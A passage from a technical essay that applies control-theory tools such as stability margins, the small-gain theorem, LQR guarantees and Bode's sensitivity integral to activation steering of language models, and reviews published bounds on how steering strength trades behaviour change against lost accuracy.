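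A margin is also reliable only if the model of the system used to calculate it is accurate at the frequency that matters. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that match a simple design model at low frequencies but scatter around it at high ones. A standard margin that suffices for a slow controller can therefore be too small for a fast one. The token loop is most vulnerable to disturbances that change sign at every token, and an operator who estimated g from averages over whole replies would have little information about how the language model behaves at that frequency.

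### The small-gain theorem

The margins so far apply to linear loops, but the small-gain theorem also covers nonlinear ones. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) state that a loop connecting two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than one. A system's gain here is the largest factor by which it can amplify the overall size of any signal. When the product is below one, a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop, so it can't build up.

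Applied directly to the token loop, the theorem gives no answer. The feature adds up every push it receives, so a small constant push eventually produces an arbitrarily large level, and the gain of that part is infinite. Engineers therefore split the loop differently. They put the error in the estimated response on one side and everything else, including the working controller, on the other. If the model's true response is (1 + Δ) times the estimate, the part of the loop that Δ sees is

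T = g/(z − 1 + g)

The peak size of T is 1 for g = 0.5 and g = 1, and 9 for g = 1.8. The theorem therefore guarantees stability as long as the size of Δ stays below 1, 1 and 0.11 respectively. For the two higher gains, this matches the exact upper limit. For g = 0.5, the theorem allows the response to be up to twice the estimate, although the true limit is four times. The guarantee is stricter here because the theorem considers only the size of Δ. At Δ = −1 the model would not respond to steering at all, so the guarantee must also stop at Δ = +1. Griggs and colleagues note that the theorem cannot determine whether many loops are stable.

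In exchange for this caution, the theorem allows Δ to vary over time, include delays or be nonlinear, as long as its gain stays below the limit. This makes it the most promising of these tools for language models. The difficulty is finding a bound on the gain that holds. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny push can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows may differ completely. The change in the text is then not bounded by any fixed multiple of the push. A bound might still hold for averages over many replies, but it would not apply to each individual reply.

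### What classical designs guarantee

Some design methods guarantee good margins, so an engineer does not have to analyse each loop to find them. The best known is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which chooses the feedback gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. When the system runs in continuous time and the controller measures its full state, the loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if the lag grows by up to 60°. This guarantee holds for every linear plant that satisfies some mild conditions.

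*Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Kashyap and Lessard, 2023) reviews why this holds. For a single control input, the optimal gains always keep L at a distance of at least 1 from −1, so the modulus margin is at least 1 and feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Changing the gain by a factor k causes instability only if L equals −1/k somewhere. L cannot equal −1/k for any k above one half, because that point is less than 1 away from −1. The phase margin follows similarly, because a point that is 1 away from zero and at least 1 away from −1 must be at least 60° from the direction of −1.

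According to Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, P. K. Wong proved the gain result in a 1975 MIT master's thesis. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended it to changes that vary with frequency and to some nonlinear changes that vary with time. Engineers still rely on these margins. For example, *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses LQR on an aircraft prone to rocking from side to side, partly because the guarantee covers every flight condition in the design.

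MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), an introductory lecture, compares three controllers for a magnet that levitates an object, all with similar peak control effort. An LQR design with its gains tripled has a phase margin of just over 80°, compared with about 70° for a design that fixes the speed of the response directly and less than 30° for a simple controller that acts on the error and its rate of change. According to the lecture, the basic guarantee covers errors that multiply the plant's whole response, while an error in one coefficient inside the plant needs its own analysis. Fine-tuning a language model changes many of its weights, so there is little reason to expect its effect on steering to be a simple multiplication.

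The guarantee weakens in discrete time, where the controller acts only at separate steps. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derived margins that depend on the system's matrices, so no single pair of numbers holds for all systems. In the token loop, LQR with equal weight on squared error and squared effort gives g = 0.62, with a gain margin of 3.2. With no weight on effort, it gives g = 1, with a gain margin of 2. LQR never gives g = 1.8, so it protects against the worst designs here, but the gain margin is finite and the modulus margin is always below 1.

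Engineers controlling a machine can recover most of the lost margin by sampling faster. Postlethwaite (2000) explained in an email, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, that the margins approach their continuous-time values as the sampling rate increases. A language model's sampling rate can't be raised this way, because a token-level controller has nothing to measure or correct between one token and the next.

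Incomplete measurement can remove the guarantee. When a controller cannot measure the full state, engineers usually add a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing values from a model of the plant. The combination is called LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. By 1975, engineers applying LQG were running into unforeseen problems. Safonov and Fan recount that an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in a simulation with moderately rough seas.

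They credit J. C. Doyle with showing in 1978, with a simple counterexample, that adding the filter can make the margins vanishingly small. Doyle's plant has two state variables, and the controller measures one of them. For any weights in the family Doyle considered, the loop is unstable if the plant responds over 6.25% more strongly than the filter assumes. Some of those weights reduce this tolerance almost to zero. The controller and the filter are each optimal for the assumed plant, but the filter uses that plant to predict the effect of every control action, so a small error in the assumed response feeds back into the estimates. Other LQG designs have good margins, but each design has to be checked separately.

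### Which margins carry over to steering

Adding a constant steering vector is open loop, so it has no gain margin. The loop in which the model reads its own generated tokens has a gain, but in the linear description the steering strength α is an input to that loop and doesn't change its gain. If strong steering changes how the model responds to its own text, the loop gain may also change. An operator would have to measure that change because no margin formula predicts it.

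Methods that measure the live activation do form a loop, so in principle they have all of these margins. Computing them would require estimating how a push on one token changes the feature on later tokens, and how much that effect varies between prompts. The margins can depend strongly on these estimates. If the feature keeps only half of its level from one token to the next, the token loop becomes unstable at g = 1.5, compared with g = 2 if it keeps all of it. A margin computed for full persistence would therefore be too optimistic for such a model.

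The guarantees for LQR transfer to steering less well than the definitions do. Activation-LQR uses the LQR method, but over a finite number of layers that all respond differently, so the continuous-time margins do not apply to it. When steering acts from token to token, the full state includes the whole text and all stored keys and values, but a controller such as CLABS uses only one component and its recent average. This is closer to the situation in Doyle's counterexample than to full measurement, although software can read activations without the sensor noise that the Kalman filter handles.

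Using a separate controller for each feature can also reduce the margins. Kashyap and Lessard studied networks in which each controller receives only part of the state. They proved that the classical margins still hold if each control input acts directly on only its own part of the system and the cost function does not couple the inputs. In a two-part example that violated the first condition, the gain margin deteriorated severely. Nearly parallel steering vectors violate the same condition, because steering one feature directly changes the other.

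### The strength margin

For constant addition, an operator can still ask how far α could rise before something unacceptable happens. The strength margin is a measured answer to that question:

strength margin = (strength at which a stated requirement first fails) / (strength in use)

Suppose an operator uses α = 1 and requires the model to answer at least 60% of a set of mathematics questions correctly. The operator repeats the test at α = 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. If the model passes at 1.5 and fails at 1.75, the strength margin is between 1.5 and 1.75, and the cautious figure to report is 1.5. The steps should be small and start from the strength in use. Jumping to a high strength and then narrowing the range is reliable only if the model keeps failing at all strengths above the first failure. Hewitt's vector produced different behaviours at different strengths, which shows that this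 condition can be false.

The strength margin also applies to feedback controllers, where it can be compared with the gain margin. If the requirement is that the error dies away, the token loop with g = 0.5 has a strength margin of 4, the same as its gain margin. If the requirement is stricter, that the loop never overshoots by more than half the starting error, it first fails at a gain of 1.5, so the strength margin is 3. With g = 1.8, the strength margin for the stricter requirement is 0.83, and a value below 1 means that the loop already fails the requirement at the strength in use. Most requirements that matter to users, such as fluent text or correct answers, would probably fail well before the loop became unstable.

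A calculated gain margin holds for every starting point and every bounded disturbance, as long as the linear model is right. The strength margin does not depend on a linear model, but it holds only for the tested conditions, which include the prompts, the model version, the layers and the sampling settings. In the invented example from the discussion of robustness, the model scored 68% in mathematics at α = 2, but 30% after someone reworded the prompts and compressed the model. If the required score is 60% and the model is normally steered at α = 1, the strength margin may be above 2 under the original conditions, but it is below 2 after those changes.

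The two margins also differ in that a gain margin shows how much the plant can change, while a strength margin does not show how much the model can change. The stability of a linear feedback loop depends on the product of the controller's gain and the plant's response, so a loop with a gain margin of 2 stays stable even if the plant responds almost twice as strongly as expected. In steering, doubling α moves the activation to a different place, where the later layers may respond differently, whereas a fine-tuned model may respond differently at the original place. The operator therefore has to change the model and measure again to learn how much change the steering tolerates.

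## Checking whether the waterbed effect applies

The token loop's trade-off between slow and fast disturbances is an example of the waterbed effect, a theorem named after the way a waterbed rises in one place when pressed down in another. The theorem doesn't apply to most steering methods because they violate at least one of its conditions. Strong steering can still look similar, since a model pushed towards one behaviour often gets worse at others. If the theorem did apply, some of that damage would be unavoidable whatever vector or controller the operator chose.

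### Bode's integral in discrete time

Hendrik Bode's original result, from 1945, applies to systems that run in continuous time. Text generation needs the version for separate steps, which Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive for a stable closed loop:

∫ ln|S| dω = 0, if the plant is stable without feedback

∫ ln|S| dω = 2π Σ ln|p|, if it has unstable poles p

The integral runs over frequencies ω from 0 to 2π radians per token. A disturbance of frequency ω repeats every 2π/ω tokens. A pole p describes a pattern that the uncorrected system multiplies by p at every step, so the pattern grows if |p| > 1.

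Dividing the integral by 2π gives the average of ln|S|. For a stable plant this average is zero, so feedback that halves disturbances over some range of frequencies must double them over an equally wide range, or amplify them by less over a wider one. For an unstable plant the average is positive. Emami-Naeini and de Roover calculate an integral of 1.2566 for a magnetic levitation system with a pole of magnitude 1.2214, so feedback amplifies disturbances by a factor of 1.22 on geometric average.

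The proof takes a few lines. Write L as a ratio of two polynomials in z, N/D, so that S = 1/(1 + L) = D/(D + N). The roots of D are the open-loop poles p, and the roots of D + N are the closed-loop poles q. If every correction takes at least one step to act, N has a lower degree than D. Both D and D + N then have the same leading coefficient and the same number of roots, which gives

ln|S| = Σ ln|z − p| − Σ ln|z − q|

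The average of ln|z − a| over the circle |z| = 1 is 0 if a lies inside or on the circle, and ln|a| if it lies outside. The closed loop is stable, so every q lies inside the circle and the second sum averages to zero. Only the unstable poles contribute to the average of the first sum.

Without the delay, the leading coefficients no longer cancel. If a part k of the loop gain acts immediately, the average of ln|S| falls by ln|1 + k|, and feedback can suppress more than it amplifies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover state the theorem for "proper" loops, which include loops without delay, but their proof relies on the cancellation and all their discrete-time examples contain a delay. Feedback can also suppress more than it amplifies in continuous time, as in their companion paper, where the loop gain (s + 1)/s² gives an integral of −π/2.

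### The trade in the token loop

The token loop's open-loop pole is at z = 1, which contributes ln 1 = 0, so the average of ln|S| is zero at every stable gain.

| | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|S\| at frequency 0.1 (one cycle in 63 tokens) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| Peak of \|S\| (one cycle in 2 tokens) | 1.33 | 2 | 10 |
| Feedback amplifies cycles shorter than | 8.7 tokens | 6 tokens | 4.3 tokens |
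| Area of ln\|S\| below zero, from 0 to π | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Area of ln\|S\| above zero, from 0 to π | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Variance of the error under random disturbances of variance 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 2.78 |

Raising the gain increases the total amplification and confines it to a narrower range, from 77% of all frequencies at g = 0.5 to 53% at g = 1.8. Both changes raise the peak. In continuous time, a designer could in principle spread the amplification thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies, but the token loop can't oscillate faster than one cycle every two tokens.

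Feedback can still help when the balance is zero, because the theorem fixes the average of a logarithm and an operator usually cares about the total error instead. Without feedback, random disturbances in the token loop accumulate and the variance of the error grows without limit, whereas with g = 1 it stays at 1. If the disturbances are mostly slow, as when a reply gradually drifts off topic, a higher gain may reduce the error further.

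### Which steering methods meet the conditions

The theorem requires a live feedback loop that is linear, responds the same way at every step, runs for many steps and has at least one step of delay.

| Method | Feedback while the model runs | Delay | Does Bode's integral apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition, decaying schedule, PID Steering with plain addition | None | – | No, S = 1 at every frequency |
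| Ablation and clamping | On the current activation | None | No, they can suppress every frequency |
| Activation-LQR | Over layers | One layer | No, there are few layers and they all differ |
| Threshold gating | Over tokens, through the text | One token | No, an on/off response is not linear |
| CLABS | Over tokens | One token | Only in its linear approximation |
| Babu and colleagues' robot controller | Over the robot's time steps | One time step | At most approximately, while its output stays below the cap |

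Adding a constant vector has a loop gain of zero, so in the linear description it shifts every token and leaves the disturbances unchanged. If a constant vector makes the model worse at mathematics, the waterbed effect is not the reason.

Clamps use feedback, but they correct the activation in the same step. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes two such methods. One sets a token's component along v to a target value when it is too low. The other, at full strength, moves a component that is below a boundary to the same distance above it. A simpler clamp that removes 90% of every deviation leaves 10% at all frequencies, so the average of ln|S| is −2.3 instead of zero.

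The trade can still affect the activation just before a clamp, which matters if a safety monitor reads it there. Suppose half of the component carries over from each token to the next, and ablation removes all of it each time. A constant disturbance then reaches the clamp at half its unsteered size, because it no longer accumulates across tokens. A disturbance that changes sign at every token reaches the clamp at 1.5 times its unsteered size, because the carried-over half no longer cancels part of it.

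Delayed feedback over tokens comes closest to meeting the conditions. In the linear equation that Eshraghi and colleagues use for CLABS, steering one token moves the component at the next, and the persistence φ is below 1, so the integral is zero. With their default controller gains and invented values of φ = 0.5 and a response of 0.2 per steered token, constant disturbances shrink to 68% of their original size and alternating ones grow by 16%. With only the proportional term, their stability condition keeps the amplification at or below 1 + φ, which is less than 2, at every frequency. The term for past errors adds little to the peak because it responds to an alternating error only a ninth as strongly as to a persistent one.

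The linear equation, however, describes CLABS only roughly. At the default gain, an error of one standard deviation changes the steering probability by 1, its entire range. If the component keeps a roughly bell-shaped distribution with that standard deviation, the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1 on more than half of tokens, and CLABS behaves like an on/off switch. Eshraghi and colleagues also restore each steered activation to its original length, keep its component along v between 0 and 40, and penalise tokens the model has already used. The penalty adds a second feedback loop over tokens, which the equation leaves out.

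Delay does more harm if the model's own loop is unstable. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) shows that a person balancing a stick must amplify errors in what they see by at least e^(τp) at some frequency, where τ is the reaction delay and p is the rate at which the stick falls. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this minimum is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of 1 metre and 6.5 for one of 0.25 metres, which is why short sticks are harder to balance. The same argument for tokens gives a minimum of p^d, where p is now the growth factor per token and d is the delay in tokens. If a tendency to repeat phrases grew by 5% per token and the controller lagged by ten tokens, the controller would amplify measurement errors at least 1.6-fold at some frequency.

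### Several steering directions at once

With several features under control, S becomes a matrix. Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove the same result for its determinant:

∫ ln|det S| dω = 0, if the plant is stable without feedback

The determinant measures how much S expands or shrinks volumes. A matrix that halves errors in one direction and doubles them in another has a determinant of 1. The formula alone would therefore allow an operator to suppress toxicity at every frequency, with all the amplification falling on some harmless feature.

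Because feedback is delayed, it can't suppress disturbances in any fixed direction more than it amplifies them overall. A new disturbance arrives at full size, whatever its direction, before feedback can respond, so the logarithm of the immediate response is ln 1 = 0. In a stable loop, the logarithm of the response, averaged over frequencies, is at least this value. At a single frequency, amplification in one direction can still offset suppression in another.

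With g = 1 for each controller, the two steering vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 behave like two independent loops. One has a gain of 1.8 and corrects errors that both features share, and the other has a gain of 0.2 and corrects differences between the two features' errors. At frequency 0.1, shared errors shrink to 0.056 of their original size and differences to 0.46. At the peaks, shared errors are amplified by a factor of 10 and differences by a factor of 1.11. The zero balance applies to each loop separately, so the weak correction of differences does not lower the peak for shared errors.

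### Systems that change over time or respond nonlinearly

Part of the theorem still holds when the dynamics change from step to step, as an example with two tokens shows. Let a and b be the errors at two successive tokens without feedback. With g = 1, feedback turns them into a and b − a. The errors (1, 1) shrink to (1, 0), while (1, −1) grow to (1, −2). This is a shear, which changes the shape of a region in the plane but not its area, so if it shrinks some pairs of errors, it must stretch others. A clamp without delay reduces both errors and therefore the area.

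The argument works for any number of steps, even when the corrections differ at each step, so it covers Activation-LQR over layers in the linear approximation. If the controller shrinks one pattern of errors across the layers, it enlarges another. This result is much weaker than Bode's, because the enlarged pattern may never occur, or may affect only early layers whose errors later layers correct.

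*An analogue of Bode's sensitivity integral for continuous-time, time-varying systems* (Iglesias, 2001) proves a version that constrains sensitivity on average for processes that continue indefinitely. It requires an exponential dichotomy, meaning that the uncorrected dynamics split into a part that shrinks and a part that grows, each at least as fast as some fixed exponential rate. To use a discrete-time counterpart for a language model, someone would have to linearise the model along a reply and show that such rates hold however long the reply becomes. Each token also adds new keys and values to the state, so the state grows during the reply.

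Nonlinear versions replace area with entropy, which measures how spread out a random quantity is. *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang, 2002) rewrites the integral as the difference between the entropy per step of a system's input and output. It shows that this difference is zero if the system without feedback is globally exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of its starting state fades quickly, whatever that state is. A language model with its prompt still in context does not meet this condition, since two different prompts can lead to different text for the whole reply. The condition might hold for a single component along v, but an operator would have to test that.

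Entropy also loses information about frequencies. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) derives Bode's formula from an entropy result only when the system is linear, the noise is stationary and Gaussian, and the controller does not change over time. In other cases, a zero entropy difference does not identify a frequency at which errors must grow.

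Learned controllers, such as a neural network that chooses α at each token, also have limits. In *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Fang and Zhu (2020) derive bounds for any controller that uses only past and present measurements. Their most general bound applies to nonlinear and random plants that respond with a delay, and it says how far any controller can reduce the error: no lower than a size set by the part of the disturbance that cannot be predicted from the past. They prove similar bounds on the output of linear plants, and the token loop reaches its bound at g = 1, where the error and the disturbance have equal variance.

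In deriving their bounds, Fang and Zhu assume that the disturbance varies continuously. In a language model, the randomness comes from choosing one token from a fixed vocabulary, so given the text so far, the next activation can take only a finite number of values. The entropy in the bound is then minus infinity, and the bound falls to zero, so it is still true but does not limit the controller. *Three laws of feedback systems* (2014) derives the related law that feedback never lowers the entropy rate, and also allows for nonlinear parts. However, such a law still does not show which behaviour would get worse.

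### Two looser analogies

A language model assigns each possible next token a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. If steering raises the probability of cheerful words from 0.3 to 0.6, the probability of all other words must fall from 0.7 to 0.4. This trade-off resembles the waterbed effect, but it holds for every model at every token, with or without feedback. It can also be harmless, because the lost probability may come from words that would have been poor choices. Bode's integral concerns how strongly a system responds to disturbances, which a fixed sum of probabilities does not limit.

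Interference between features that share directions is a better explanation than the waterbed effect for why steering damages other behaviour, and it grows with steering strength. A better vector can reduce interference, but no linear controller can avoid the trade-off imposed by Bode's integral if the integral's conditions hold. An operator who mistakes interference for a waterbed effect may therefore accept damage that a different vector would avoid.

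### An experiment that would distinguish them

To detect a true waterbed effect, a researcher would need a controller that measures the component along v at each token and adds a correction proportional to the error, starting at the next token. The size of the correction should vary continuously, because CLABS's random choice of which tokens to steer adds noise. The researcher should also switch off the limits on the component and the penalty for repeated tokens.

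Before closing the loop, the researcher can steer a single token and record how long the effect lasts. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) includes a suitable intervention, Prefix Steering, whose shortest form steers only the last input token. From the recorded response, the researcher can estimate φ and the effect per push, and use them to predict S at each frequency.

The main comparison needs three sets of replies to the same prompts:

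- The first set has no steering.
- The second has feedback, at several gains.
- The third replays the corrections recorded in the second set, but with different random choices of tokens, so the pushes have the same sizes and timing but no longer respond to the errors.

Interference depends on the size of the pushes, so it should appear in both steered sets. A waterbed effect should appear only in the set with live feedback, where slow variations should be smaller and fast ones larger than in the unsteered replies. If the linear model is right, the logarithm of the ratio between the spectra of these two sets should also average to about zero across frequencies at every gain.

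Adding a delay would help distinguish the waterbed effect from interference. In the token loop with g = 0.5, one extra token of delay leaves |S| at 0.20 at frequency 0.1, but raises its peak from 1.33 to 2.2 and moves the peak from cycles of two tokens to cycles of about seven. There is no reason to expect interference to produce a new peak at that frequency.

Existing methods can measure the spectra. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) separates each neuron's activations across the tokens of a text into five frequency bands. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) computes the share of a model's activation energy above a chosen frequency. For this test, the researcher would have to compare the absolute energy in each band, because the share above a chosen frequency rises whenever slow variation shrinks, even if fast variation stays the same.

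No published steering study appears to have run this experiment. Nguyen and colleagues examine overshoot over layers, where these frequencies do not apply. Eshraghi and colleagues vary the gains of a controller that acts over tokens, but they report averages over whole replies. When half of the tokens were steered, their feedback method, CLABS, reduced toxicity by 0.24 at a perplexity of 8.6, while steering with a constant probability reduced it by 0.12 at a perplexity of 9.8. Feedback improved both averages, but neither would show an increase in fast variation. The replies in that comparison had at most 64 tokens, about one cycle at frequency 0.1, so a proper test would also need much longer text.

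## Predicting benefit and damage from steering strength

Most steering adds a fixed vector and forms no feedback loop, so stability margins and the waterbed effect can't predict how much damage a given strength will do. Several theories cover this open-loop case by tracing how the added vector changes the model's output. In its last step, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and makes the token's probability proportional to e raised to that score. Raising one token's score by 1 relative to another's therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e, or about 2.7. The theories make different assumptions about how steering changes these scores.

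### A floor on behaviour and a ceiling on correct answers

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive a lower bound on the benefit of steering and an upper bound on the ability the model keeps. They consider one-token answers and measure behaviour by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, so B runs from −1 to 1. The steering strength is r, for vectors of length one.

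The first bound needs two assumptions. The final activation must move by a distance of λr, where λ is a constant for the prompt. Each unit of that movement must also raise the score of every aligned answer by at least Δ relative to every misaligned answer. If B0 is the behaviour without steering, the theorem states that

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B0)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and arctanh is its inverse. With B0 = −0.5 and Δλ = 0.5, the bound is 0.60 at r = 2.5 and 0.96 at r = 5.

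The proof, however, ends with Δλ/2 in place of Δλ, and a two-answer model shows that the smaller figure is correct. Suppose the aligned answer has a probability of 25% and the misaligned one 75%, so that B0 is −0.5. At r = 2.5, steering raises the aligned answer's relative score by 1.25. This multiplies its odds by 3.5, from 1:3 to about 1.16:1. Its probability becomes 54% and B becomes 0.08, well short of the 0.60 given by the stated formula. An operator who relied on that formula would use half the strength needed to guarantee a given B.

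The second bound concerns questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering changes the scores of the likeliest answers at random, by amounts proportional to r. Some wrong answers then gain on the correct one and others lose. A gain of 1 multiplies a wrong answer's relative probability by 2.72 and a loss of 1 multiplies it by 0.37. The average of the two is 1.54, so wrong answers gain on balance. For small changes this effect is quadratic: gains and losses of 0.1 average to a factor of 1.005, and those of 0.2 to 1.02. The resulting bound on P, the probability of a correct answer, is

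P ≤ P0 / [P0 + (1 − P0) c (1 + (λσβr)²/2)]

P0 is the probability without steering, σ is the spread of the random changes per unit of movement, and β depends on the question. The constant c is at most 0.5, because the proof counts only part of the wrong answers' probability.

The table uses the values above for behaviour, and P0 = 0.8, c = 0.45 and λσβ = 0.4 for correct answers.

| | r = 0 | r = 2.5 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
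|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on behaviour, as stated | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Floor on behaviour, as proved | −0.50 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Ceiling on the chance of a correct answer | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The ceiling starts above the model's actual 0.80 and drops below it only at r ≈ 3.9, so the theorem doesn't establish any loss at lower strengths. At higher strengths it proves that some loss must occur but doesn't limit how large it is, since a model that gets every answer wrong also stays below the ceiling. If the correct answer receives the largest push of all T likely answers, steering makes it more probable. The proof excludes this case and the opposite one, where the correct answer receives the smallest push, so the ceiling holds with probability 1 − 2/T. That is 80% for ten likely answers and 50% for a question with four options.

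Wolf and colleagues infer from the ceiling's slow initial fall that weak steering leaves performance relatively unharmed. An upper bound can't support that inference, but their assumption of random noise partly does. If a question has two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.80, shifting its relative score up or down by 0.5 changes that probability to 0.87 or 0.71, which average 0.79. A shift of 0.5 is about the size of the noise they measured at r = 1 in one Llama 2 model. Over many such questions, the mean probability falls by about one percentage point, while the individual probabilities move by seven to nine. A benchmark average can therefore stay almost the same even when many individual answers become less reliable.

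This loss has no counterpart in linear control theory, where random pushes of equal size in opposite directions cancel on average. The exponential in a language model's last step turns such pushes into a net gain for wrong answers.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption of random noise is doubtful when the question is related to the steered behaviour. For example, if the steering vector also encodes formality, it will push all formal answers in the same direction. These effects don't cancel across questions, so the average can rise or fall in proportion to r, even at small strengths.

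The requirement that steering favour every aligned answer over every misaligned one is also strict. Wolf and colleagues prove a version that allows exceptions, provided these answers start with little probability, but it holds only up to a maximum steering strength. A misaligned answer that gains probability faster than the aligned ones will eventually dominate, however unlikely it was at first, so the lower bound on behaviour can't keep rising as steering gets stronger.

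### The tests on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their bounds mainly on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. They steered the base model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. In all four cases, a steering strength of r = 2.5 was enough to change B from negative to positive. At that strength, the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions in law, genetics and computer science fell only moderately. Performance on a coding test peaked near r = 0.

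The measured curves had the predicted shapes, but the fitted constants did not match direct measurements. Fitting the stated formula to the behaviour curves required Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements of how far steering separated the scores gave 0.1 to 0.4. Including the factor of one half from the proof would double the fitted values and widen the gap. The direct measurements also used the average separation between aligned and misaligned answers, although the theorem requires the smallest. If Δλ were 0.2, the proved floor at r = 5 would be only −0.05, so the formula fits the curves well but guarantees little about them. The constants for correct answers agreed better, with λσβ between 0.33 and 0.66 in the fits and between 0.1 and 0.4 in the direct measurements.

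Another reason the curve for harmful instructions is smooth, as Wolf and colleagues explain, is that it averages over 100 instructions whose responses flipped at different strengths. The model always chose its most likely token in that test, so its response to each instruction changed abruptly from refusal to compliance, or the reverse. A small change in strength can therefore reverse the response to a particular prompt even where the average rises gently.

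### Why token probabilities rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues start from a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each context has its own freely chosen vector, which a single matrix turns into scores, with no layers or attention. They assume that the trained model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, that each concept is a separate set of tokens, and that each context contains tokens from only one concept. They acknowledge that the assumptions about concepts are unrealistic.

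In this model, adding αv raises a token's score by αM, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is after contexts that show the target concept than after contexts that do not. The steered probability is therefore proportional to p e^(αM), where p is the original probability.

A token gains probability as long as its M is higher than the average M of the tokens the model would currently choose. But raising α shifts probability towards tokens with high M, which raises that average. The average eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M, and each token's probability falls from then on. An invented example with four tokens, steered towards joy, shows the pattern:

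| | M | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| "happy" | 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| "fine" | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "sad" | −1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Increase in cross-entropy | | 0 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11.7 |

The probability of "fine" peaks at about α = 0.5 and that of "happy" at about 1.6. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak before those inside it, so there is a range of strengths at which joyful words are still becoming more likely while the others become less likely. Beyond that range, probability concentrates on one word. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises throughout, from 0.10 to nearly 1, so a test that only counts joyful words would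 not detect this concentration.

In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the response, so scaling up a fixed input can't make the response rise and then fall. The rise and fall occurs here because token probabilities must sum to one, so increasing some decreases others.

### Damage near zero and at very large strength

Cross-entropy, the last row of the table, is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so lower values are better. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for small α

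increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½Vα²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model would predict, averaged over contexts. No term proportional to α appears because training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. In the example V is 1.07, so the formula predicts increases of 0.13 at α = 0.5 and 0.53 at α = 1. The exact figures of 0.16 and 0.70 show how the approximation begins to fail.

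Unlike a ceiling, this formula can show that the damage is small when the steering strength α is near zero. But it applies to data on which the unsteered model is already optimal. On a benchmark where that model does badly, a term proportional to α can appear and weak steering may improve the score, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. The formula also averages over all contexts, so it doesn't limit the damage in any single context.

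The simplified model is misleading at very large strengths because its cross-entropy grows without limit, while a real model's levels off. Real models rescale activations before each layer and again before computing the scores. The layers above the intervention can therefore add only a bounded amount to the residual stream, which becomes negligible next to αv as α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores then approach those the model's last step would give to the rescaled steering vector alone, so the output no longer depends on the prompt.

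This limit conflicts with a corollary by Wolf and colleagues, in which strong enough steering brings B arbitrarily close to 1 for any prompt. They assume that the final activation keeps moving in proportion to the steering strength, but rescaling prevents this. The limit also shows that robustness is not enough as a goal, because a model steered this strongly is useless even though changes in the prompt do not affect it at all.

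### The tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most of the concept-related tokens they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths, in line with the theory.

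The predictions for whole concepts were less accurate. Under the theory, the target concept should become more common along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger, and in most cases it did. In one exception, a steered Gemma 3 1B produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model counted as expressions of evil. The curve rose early, dipped and rose again. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise. In other cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. Steering at early layers also matched the theory less well, because the tokens that came to dominate often had little to do with the concept.

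Under its standard instruction, the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A high score on these curves therefore doesn't mean the text was usable.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The theories so far describe what steering does to the output. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask instead whether another prompt could have produced a steered activation naturally. They prove that, with probability one over the model's random starting weights, no prompt could.

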